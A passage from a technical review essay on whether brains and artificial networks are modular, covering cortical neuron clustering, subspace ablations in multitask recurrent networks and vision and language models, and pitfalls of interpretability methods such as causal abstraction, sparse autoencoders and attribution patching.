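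They also derived how far clustering limits a second measure, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activity spreads evenly. For M conditions and k randomly placed clusters, its maximum is

PRmax = M k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

where σ is the spread of responses within a cluster. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters (σ = 0), the maximum is about 3.0. With the same four clusters and σ = 1, it is about 7.8. Neurons in a tight cluster act like one large neuron, so they add no dimensions. The participation ratio did rise with distance from the primary senses, and the formula predicted its values fairly well (rank correlation 0.72).

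This does not fully explain why most regions lack clusters. The primary visual area has clusters, yet its shattering dimensionality is also close to the maximum. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that the two can coexist, and that random nonlinear connections already produce high-dimensional activity. Diverse responses may therefore be a network's starting point, in which case no special advantage is needed to explain them. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to collect the recordings, similarly suggests that a less structured brain is easier to build because axons need not find precise targets. The significance of dimensionality is also in dispute. The Transmitter's *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (2026) warns that too much emphasis on one interpretation of it could mislead the field.

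### Studies that did find clusters

Neural activity can be modular in another basis even if the neurons don't form clusters. Posani and colleagues distinguish "explicit" modularity, in which separate groups of neurons serve different contexts, from "implicit" modularity, in which the activity has the same geometry but is rotated, so that separate subspaces share neurons. A search for clusters of neurons could miss implicit modularity.

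In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) looked for both in mice. The animals heard two tones a second apart, waited another second, and licked a spout if the tones matched. They had to remember a tone during the first delay and a planned action during the second. The team recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex.

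They first looked for subspaces by training a linear classifier on prefrontal activity in the first delay to tell whether the tone had been high or low. The same classifier, applied to the second delay, could tell whether the mouse was about to lick. The design kept the first tone and the choice uncorrelated, so a correlation between them could not explain this result. The same directions of activity therefore held two different kinds of memory. Another subspace, shared by the two tones, carried sound identity while each was playing. The sharing between memories was weaker in the parietal cortex.

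Then they looked at individual neurons, describing each by its responses to the four tone pairs in four periods of the trial. The distribution of these responses differed from a single Gaussian in both areas, and the best-fitting mixture had four clusters in the prefrontal cortex and three in the parietal. One prefrontal cluster contributed most to reading out the tones as they played, and another to reading out the memories. Neurons in the same cluster were not grouped together in the tissue, so an atlas with finer regions would not have revealed the clusters.

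This seems to conflict with the mouse-wide study, where even pooled prefrontal neurons formed no clusters. The task may be the reason, since Osako's required two separable operations, each performed twice. Osako and colleagues also analysed the sound and memory periods separately, which makes it easier to see neurons that specialise in one of them, while Posani and colleagues mainly used totals over the trial. The two studies also used different criteria for clusters. Osako's four clusters need not have gaps between them, because a mixture model may need several Gaussians to fit one lopsided cloud.

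Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, analysed 1,008 neurons recorded while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They rescaled each response to the same overall strength and clustered them without reference to any decision variable. Separately, they grouped the responses by candidate variables and looked for the set of variables that best reproduced the first grouping. The responses fell into categories corresponding to the value of an individual offer, the value of the chosen offer, and which juice the monkey chose.

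They also used artificial data to show that an older test, which looked for a gap between neurons best explained by one variable and those best explained by another, could find categories where none existed and miss real ones. Their own analysis sorted "responses", each of which is one neuron in one time window, and the 1,008 neurons supplied 2,047 of them. Even if the categories of response are distinct, a neuron could therefore change category during a trial.

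There is still little causal evidence for the clusters. When Osako and colleagues used light to silence either whole area in mice, performance fell in nearly every phase of the task, so silencing at that scale did not separate sound processing from memory. They then trained artificial recurrent networks to reproduce the mouse activity, and silencing particular clusters in those networks impaired particular operations. The team has not yet done the equivalent experiment in mice but plans to inhibit the modules at different points in the task, according to the Picower Institute at MIT.

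### Levels of explanation are not sizes of part

Neuroscientists often describe these disagreements as being about the right "level", a word with two meanings. It can mean the size of the parts, or one of David Marr's three kinds of explanation: computation, algorithm and physical implementation. Osako's tone task can fill every combination of the two:

| Kind of explanation | Larger part | Smaller part |
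|---|---|---|
| Computation | Decide whether two tones match | Keep the first tone available for a second |
| Algorithm | Store, compare, respond | Hold the stored item along one direction of activity |
| Implementation | The medial prefrontal cortex | One cluster of its neurons |

Moving from a brain region to a neuron changes the column but not the row. Moving from a neuron to a subspace may also change the row, if the researcher treats the subspace as a representation that the neurons realise.

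That second move is the subject of *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), by the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. On the view they call Sherringtonian, specific neurons and the connections between them explain cognition. On the Hopfieldian view, the explanation lies in the space of a whole population's activity and in how the activity moves through it, and which neurons take part is secondary. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition. If they are right, the scarcity of neuron clusters matters less, because explaining cognition doesn't require individual neurons to have clear functions. But surgeons and experimenters have to act on tissue, so they still need to know which neurons carry a subspace.

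Other researchers dispute localisation at the scale of whole regions. In 2018 MIT News reported a study of six cortical regions in which neurons in every region fell on a continuum between processing what an animal saw and assigning it to a category. "The cortex is not modular," said Earl Miller, one of the researchers. The same article noted that each region still had its own general pattern. Finding category information in many regions refutes the idea that only one region holds it, but the regions could still divide the labour by using the same information differently.

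Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*. Two monkeys made 41,106 choices about the direction of moving dots, for rewards of varying size, while the researchers recorded from a visual motion area and the prefrontal cortex at the same time. Both areas carried the same signals but arranged them differently, and stimulating each area changed the monkeys' choices in a different way. These different effects are weaker evidence than a double dissociation, but they would be hard to explain if the two areas had the same function.

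## Networks trained on several tasks: no modules among neurons, modules among subspaces

Recordings from the cortex cover a small sample of neurons, usually in an animal that knows one task. With an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, train the network on many tasks at once and switch off any group of neurons. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues did this to test whether separate groups of neurons come to serve separate tasks.

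They trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys. In the Go task, the network must respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task, in the opposite direction. In the decision tasks, it must respond towards the stronger of two stimuli. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

### Clusters that depend on the activation function

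For each neuron and task, Yang and colleagues computed the task variance, which is how much the neuron's activity varies between the task's stimuli. Grouping neurons with similar values gave about 15 clusters in the network they examined most closely. Silencing clusters showed that some of them had distinct causal roles. Two of the decision tasks used the same stimuli, delivered through two input channels, and differed only in which channel counted. Silencing one cluster ruined the first task and left the second intact, while silencing another had the opposite effect. A third cluster mattered for all the decision tasks. The network therefore had modules made of whole neurons, along with some neurons shared between tasks.

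But the clusters depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its activity. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh runs from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that learned every task, more than 80% of the networks with softplus or the similar ReLU function had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the smallest number the clustering procedure could return. They had no explanation for this, and suggested studying networks without clusters through the activity of the whole population instead.

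The order of training also mattered. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, many more neurons took part in both of the two-channel tasks, even though these networks used ReLU.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, proposed that tanh networks have clusters that are "not aligned to unit axes". They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and measured each neuron's variance separately for each period of a task, such as stimulus, memory and response. Periods that required similar computations resembled one another in the tanh networks much as they did in the softplus networks, and untrained networks matched this pattern less well. This evidence is indirect, because all the cluster removals they showed were in a softplus network.

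They also gave a reason why positive activity should favour modules made of neurons. Suppose two computations will disturb each other unless their patterns of activity, x and y, are at right angles. That means

Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ = 0

If activity can't be negative, none of these products can be negative, so the sum is zero only when every product is zero. Each neuron must then be inactive in at least one of the two patterns, and the computations end up in different neurons. (Softplus activity never quite reaches zero, but it can come very close.) Tanh activity can be negative, so patterns at right angles can share neurons. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet each uses both neurons.

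I would expect this argument to also apply to the cut-off version of tanh, which is never negative, but most of Yang's networks with that function had only two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues did find neuron-aligned structure in their non-negative networks. They penalised high activity during training, which strengthens the effect, and they measured how many neurons were nearly inactive in each period instead of counting clusters. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

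A tanh network differs from a softplus-like network by more than a rotation of its axes. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compares the paths that activity follows during a trial, using a projection that rotating the axes would not change. In example networks trained on two simple tasks, the paths had a different shape with tanh than with ReLU or sigmoid, which both keep activity from going negative.

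### Three ways to redraw the axes

Saha and colleagues tested Driscoll's proposal by ablation. They describe a network's activity h, a list of D numbers, in new coordinates:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The block z_A is meant to hold what function A needs, z_B what function B needs, and z_res everything else. To remove function A, they compute z, set z_A to zero and convert the result back with Q⁻¹. They repeat this at every time step while the network performs a task.

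Saha and colleagues call the separation unit-level modularity when Q is a reordering, orthogonal modularity when Q is a rotation, and linear modularity when Q is a linear map with limited distortion. They limit the distortion by bounding the map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest.

Tilted axes help when, for example, a layer carries a quantity a along one direction and b along another, 60 degrees away. A rotation can align its first axis with a's direction, but its second axis must be perpendicular to the first, so it can't align with b's. Setting the second coordinate to zero to remove b leaves a + b/2 where a should be. A linear map can use a and b as coordinates, so either can be removed without changing the other.

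Without a limit on the condition number, a linear map could separate any two directions that differ at all. The map in this example needs a condition number of about 1.7, but it would need about 115 if the two directions were only one degree apart.

In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple readouts. One must produce the right output for task A from z_A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from z_B. The objective doesn't penalise a block for also containing information about the other task. An optimiser can't adjust a reordering gradually, so they first let each neuron spread over several positions and then round to the nearest true reordering. The search for a rotation starts from a ranking of the neurons by task variance, and the search for a linear map starts from the rotation already found. They estimate how well the two tasks dissociate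 every 100 training rounds and keep the best version at the end.

They then measure accuracy on 500 new trials per task and compute a double-dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max[ min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 ]

Each Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and each Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two targeted drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops. A large targeted drop on one task therefore can't make up for a small one on the other.

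### What the ablations found

The main comparison used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 of Yang's tasks, with over 95% accuracy on each. Saha and colleagues measured each neuron's variance in the Anti task and a basic decision task, which have no computation in common. They counted a neuron as specialised if its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this criterion, 74% of the neurons in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30% of those in the tanh network were.

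| How the two blocks were formed | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network looks entirely non-modular when the blocks are made of neurons, and choosing the neurons better hardly changes this. Rotating the axes reveals a clear double dissociation, much as Driscoll and colleagues had proposed. But the tanh network never separates as cleanly as the softplus network, so the activation function seems to affect more than how the modules align with the neurons.

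In the softplus column, the best linear map scored 0.70 and the best rotation scored 0.73, even though every rotation is an allowed linear map and the best linear map should therefore score at least as high. The scores describe only the best transformation that the search found, so a low score might mean only that the search failed.

The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the choice of axes. Saha and colleagues also paired the basic decision task with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which the network must ignore one input channel. Even with the most favourable linear map, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus network or 0.002 in the tanh network. A low index is expected for the delayed version if it requires everything the basic task requires, plus memory, because removing what the network uses for the basic task would then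 harm performance on both.

These failures also suggest that an ablation can't easily get a high score just by deleting one task's cue while the rest of the processing is shared. Each task has its own cue, including those in the overlapping pairs, but the method still did not separate those pairs. The search may simply have missed this solution, though.

A second experiment used a harder task, based on a 2013 study of monkeys by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Ten tanh networks received noisy signals about motion and colour at the same time, and a cue indicated which to report. Saha and colleagues tried blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions. Blocks of neurons and blocks of rotated axes scored close to zero at every size. Linear maps with 15-dimensional blocks scored 0.28 on average.

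In these trained networks, changing the basis changes whether the network looks modular, even when the size of the unit stays the same. The invented two-neuron layer could not provide this evidence. Size also mattered, but only in the right basis. With linear maps, the index rose until the blocks had about 15 to 20 dimensions and then levelled off.

The average accuracies in these networks show what an index of this size means in practice:

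| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The weaker intended effect is the drop of 31.4 points on colour, and the worse side effect is the drop of 3.6 points on colour when the motion subspace is removed. The difference gives an index of about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but each question has only two possible answers, so a network reduced to guessing would still score 50%, and the index here would reach at most about 0.37. For the same reason, the 0.28 is not directly comparable with the scores for the 11-task networks, where responses can point in any direction.

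In the last row of the table, removing everything outside the two subspaces lowers performance on both tasks by about 15 points. Each subspace can be removed separately, but the two don't contain everything the tasks depend on, and the rest is shared or redundant. A researcher could use this result to delete one function, but could not understand the whole of either function by studying its subspace alone.

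Saha and colleagues also tried an older method that finds the single direction that best predicts each quantity. These directions predicted motion and colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76) and were almost at right angles to each other, so judged by selectivity, they look like excellent modules. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on them.

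### Images and sentences: separation without ablation

Saha and colleagues then applied the same three transformations to pretrained vision and language models. There they used retrieval instead of ablations, testing whether items that share a property lie close together in the subspace meant for that property.

For images, the two properties were content (the objects and their layout) and style (texture, palette and artistic rendering). The researchers redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They then trained Q so that different renderings of one scene lie close together in the content subspace, and different scenes in one style lie close together in the style subspace. The training is contrastive, meaning that it rewards Q for placing an image closer to its match than to other images.

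The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. The researchers looked at each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the next table, the style ratio is the share of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by their share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the equivalent for content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. The figures are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

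| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other vision models followed the same pattern, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not. Even with a linear map, the style ratios of the five ResNets were only about 1.1 to 1.25. Searches in their style subspaces also retrieved images of the same scene almost as often as searches in their content subspaces did. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that linear methods can't easily separate. Convolution can't be the reason, because style and content separated well in two other convolutional families, VGG and ConvNeXt.

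For language models, the properties were grammar and meaning. Each sentence had paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and counterparts built on the same grammatical template with different words. In the grammar test, the task was to find one sentence with the same template among 70 paraphrases. In the meaning test, it was to find one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template. The score is the advantage of the right subspace over the wrong one, as a share of the right one's accuracy:

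score = (accuracy of the right subspace − accuracy of the wrong one) ÷ accuracy of the right subspace

So a grammar score of 0.94 means that the meaning subspace found the grammatical match 6% as often as the grammar subspace did. The table gives the scores for the single nearest neighbour, with grammar first and meaning second.

| Model | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
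| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

(At one point Saha and colleagues attribute the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, but their appendix lists the two models separately.) Rotation accounts for most of the improvement in all three models. They are small and old, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models.

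Shared words could be a simpler explanation for the matches. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words with the original, which makes matching by meaning easier. Their printed examples of sentences with the same grammar also share small words such as "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that captures these words could match the sentences without representing grammatical structure, although the researchers measured little overlap between words at the same positions across the whole set.

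Some outside evidence supports the idea that the subspaces capture real distinctions. When Saha and colleagues used them to predict human brain scans, the style subspace did better in early visual areas and the content subspace did better in later ones, which fits what neuroscientists already believed about those areas. In the language areas, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the grammar subspace, but the undivided representation did better than either.

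Retrieval measures selectivity, so these results don't show that anyone could remove grammar from GPT-2 XL and leave meaning intact. The motion and colour networks contained directions that were highly informative but almost useless as targets for ablation. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step, such as whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

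### Could the search have created the separation?

With enough freedom, a trained transformation might produce two neat subspaces from almost any activity. In the recurrent networks, Q changes only the description of the activity until the researchers set a block to zero. The rest of the network is fixed, so if the network then fails at one task but still performs the other, that is a fact about the network, however they found the block. It is still uncertain whether the block is a natural part of the network or one of many that would pass the test. The retrieval experiments have no ablation to provide this check, and their result depends more heavily on the search.

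In one of several controls, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map in the motion and colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random orientations. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26 and the random ones 0.0009, so stretching alone doesn't create a dissociation. But a random orientation in 256 dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything useful, so this is a weak test.

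They also shuffled the motion and colour targets and trained the maps again, which gave an index of 0.01. When they shuffled the content and style labels of the images, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1. These controls are better because the search was as flexible as before. They show that the search can't separate arbitrary labels, but they don't test it on two properties that are both present in the activity and that the network doesn't process separately.

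Another control comes closer to that case. Saha and colleagues drew digits in 100 styles and tried to use the method to separate an image's exact content from its category (which digit it shows). Content determines category, so any subspace that encodes content also encodes category. The method failed, as it should have, with a category score of −0.08, compared with a style score of 0.57 in the matching content-and-style experiment. This is reassuring, but the failure follows from the definitions of the two properties. A more informative test would use properties that vary independently in the images and that a network is known to process together.

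The limit on distortion also calls for some caution, because some maps reached condition numbers of around 10,000 when the researchers varied the sizes of the subspaces in Swin-Base. In the two-direction example above, such a map could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Most maps were much less extreme, and the separation did not depend on the extreme ones.

The controls did not include an untrained network. Images in the same style share colours and textures before any network processes them, and sentences with the same template share length and rhythm. A network with random weights might preserve enough of these similarities for a trained map to find them. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the retrieval scores how much of the separation the models learned and how much was already in the inputs.

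## Random networks: does the search create the modules it finds?

Finding modules among a network's units means less when the analyst has more freedom to redefine those units. A rotation of the axes of a layer with 256 neurons has 32,640 free parameters, an unrestricted linear map has 65,536, and a map that is itself a neural network can have as many as the analyst likes.

Untrained networks, whose weights are still random, are a good test of a search method. If a method finds the same structure in them as in trained networks, the result does not show that training created the structure. Saha and colleagues tried random maps and shuffled labels, but only on trained networks.

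### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is one way to argue that a network has a separate part for each step of a computation. It matches the network to an algorithm by assigning each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network's activity. Changing that part must affect the network's answer just as changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

Take a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. One algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the results. To test it, an analyst performs an interchange intervention, which copies the value of one variable from another input:

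| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| A A B C, with the first variable copied from D E F F | No | No | Yes |

The analyst runs the network on A A B C, replaces the activity that supposedly holds the first variable with the same activity recorded on D E F F, and checks whether the answer changes to "yes". Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

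The variables don't have to match single neurons. The analyst can first convert the activity to new coordinates, as Saha and colleagues did. The conversion must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

### Any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the conversion, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

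- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can hold unlimited information. The map encodes each pattern of activity so that any one coordinate identifies the whole pattern. Swapping a coordinate then produces a mixed code that no ordinary input produces, so the map can be defined to decode it into activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map is a lookup table for the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could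 learn such a map from data.

Their experiments show that something similar can happen in practice. They compared rotations with a flexible map in the form of a reversible neural network. In small networks trained on the pairs task, accuracy with rotations fell in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to separate in earlier layers. The flexible map scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so this difference disappeared. It also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks.

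A more telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The expressions "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one group of networks to keep the first expression's steps in their second layer, and another group to keep the second expression's steps there. In that layer, rotations perfectly fitted the algorithm a network was trained to use, but fitted the other algorithm only about 75% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. The flexible map fitted both algorithms almost perfectly, so its fit did not show which one a network used.

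They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on completing sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". The algorithm's one variable records which of the two names appears again. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. During training, the rotations' scores followed the largest model's actual performance more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a rotation may supply part of the answer.

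The test sentences in this experiment were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still fitted perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on particular names. This makes the result less alarming, but only for analysts who change the relevant details between training and testing, in this case the names.

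Sutter and colleagues call the remaining problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but one who allows non-linear maps has no principled way to limit their complexity.

### Dictionary features without training

Sparse autoencoders are another way to search for units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as trained and with random weights. As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

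A language model explained what activated each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated that feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained weights, so the test distinguished the two to some extent.

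A simple model shows how a random network can have features that are easy to explain. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few non-zero entries, such as which words are present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries are active, but along new directions. An autoencoder may then find a feature for the word "bank" even though the network has learned nothing. That feature would correctly describe what the network carries, but it would be a mistake to credit it to training. Real layers are not linear, and Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activity look sparser than their input. They leave open which effect matters more.

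Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that features become more abstract in later layers. In the random models, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Each dictionary feature has a direction and an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. They fixed either the directions or the encoder vectors at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Most of their tests used Google's Gemma-2-2B.

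| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs, and the range covers several settings. Causal editing means changing one fact while leaving related ones alone, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. The score averages success at changing the fact and success at preserving the related ones.

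Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained autoencoders holds only for the second row, whose directions are not fully random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point r, so it can become 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r that training prefers. Up to 36% of its squared length can therefore be learned, and the encoder is trained too. The last two rows are cleaner tests, and their scores are clearly worse. In the last column, an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, since it leaves all the related facts alone. The fixed dictionaries keep roughly a third to three fifths of the trained dictionary's advantage over that score.

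The results are more damaging for tests that pick the best feature. When only the single feature that best detected a concept was used, such as the sentiment of a review, random directions did as well as trained ones in one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some will match a concept by chance.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even a search for a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined interventions that copy the activity along one direction v from input A to input B:

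new activity on B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here h_B is the original activity on B, and p_A and p_B are the activities along v on the two inputs. Suppose the layer has two coordinates, c and d. Coordinate c is 1 on A and −1 on B but has no effect on later layers, while d does affect them but is 0 on both inputs.

| Copied from A to B | c on B | d on B | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | No |
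| c | 1 | 0 | No |
| d | −1 | 0 | No |
| Both coordinates | 1 | 0 | No |
| Only the direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The diagonal direction seems to control the output only because the intervention turns a difference in c into a change in d that neither input produces. Ablation can have the same effect. Setting the activity along the diagonal to zero on B gives c = −0.5 and d = 0.5, which may also change the output. So if a search chose the direction, a successful ablation is weaker evidence than it seems.

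Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model on the task with two names. It lay in an MLP block that earlier work had found contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP blocks can easily contain such directions. If a block has four times as many neurons as output dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity do not affect its output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. The test could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

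Part of this dispute is about the choice of basis. If we describe the same layer by e = (c + d)/√2 and f = (c − d)/√2, both coordinates differ between A and B, and later layers respond to e − f. In this basis, the intervention changes one of two active parts that normally cancel, instead of activating a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. But their results would then imply that a model contains such cancelling pairs in every MLP block between two parts that communicate, which they think is implausible.

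Algebra alone can't show which of these descriptions is right, but swapping the whole layer is a useful check. If that has no effect but swapping one direction does, that direction is probably not where the model normally performs the function. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, and supported this with further experiments on its role in the model's computation.

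### Several explanations for six neurons

A search restricted to whole neurons can also find more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and every set of neurons.

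Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. Two different algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, each in several places. The task has only four possible inputs, so there was little data to rule out circuits or interpretations. Larger tasks might leave fewer candidates.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. For example, a developer who wants to remove a skill can delete any part whose removal works. But finding one such part does not show that the rest of the network lacks the skill.

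### What each safeguard can settle

Restricting the allowed transformations reduces the risk of a false match but does not remove it. Allowing only rotations made it possible to distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one in the networks of Sutter and colleagues. But the misleading direction in Makelov's example is linear, so banning flexible transformations would not exclude it.

Held-out data can rule out memorisation if the analyst withholds whatever the map might memorise. For example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* approximates a network's activity with the formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ and rᵢ are item and role vectors, and W and b are fitted to the network. The formula still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the word had appeared only in other roles during fitting. Such a test would not expose Makelov's illusion,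 though, because a direction that relies on a consistent difference between inputs will also work on new inputs.

If a random network scores as high as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training created the structure. A higher score for the trained network shows that training made a difference, but not that the units are the right ones. The type of random network also matters. In Heap and colleagues' work, random networks gave results closer to those of the trained models when their weights had the same scale as the trained weights than when they kept the models' original starting weights. Random labels instead test whether the search can fit a distinction that does not exist.

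Reporting the number of free parameters helps readers judge how impressive a match is, especially alongside the amount of data, though it isn't conclusive by itself. In one of Sutter and colleagues' tests, the flexible map scored over 99% on its training data when it had only 1,000 examples to fit, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million.

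## Six tasks in five language models: components, neurons and dictionary features

Most circuit searches in language models choose among units that the architecture already has, so they allow less freedom than a trained rotation. The analyst still decides how large those units are. Li and Subramani ran the same search twice on the same models, once over components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once over the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. An MLP block is the set of all its neurons, so moving from blocks to neurons changes the granularity without rotating any axes.

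The study covered base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. Each example paired a clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that had nearly the same form but a different answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | How the corrupted prompt differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Other numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One changed word flips the answer |
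| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with whichever of two names is not repeated | The names are swapped |
| Coloured objects | Answer a multiple-choice question about a short passage | The options are reordered |
| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (two tasks) | Answer multiple-choice science exam questions | The options are reordered |

### How attribution picks a circuit

The most direct way to measure a unit's importance is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one unit's activity with its value on the corrupted prompt, and sees how far the probability of the right answer falls. This takes a separate run for every unit, which is impractical for 300,000 neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a unit's activity changes:

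estimated effect = (activity on corrupted prompt − activity on clean prompt) × gradient

The estimate goes wrong where the output has levelled off. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer rises one for one with a unit's activity until the activity reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activity is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted activity lowers the log-probability by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

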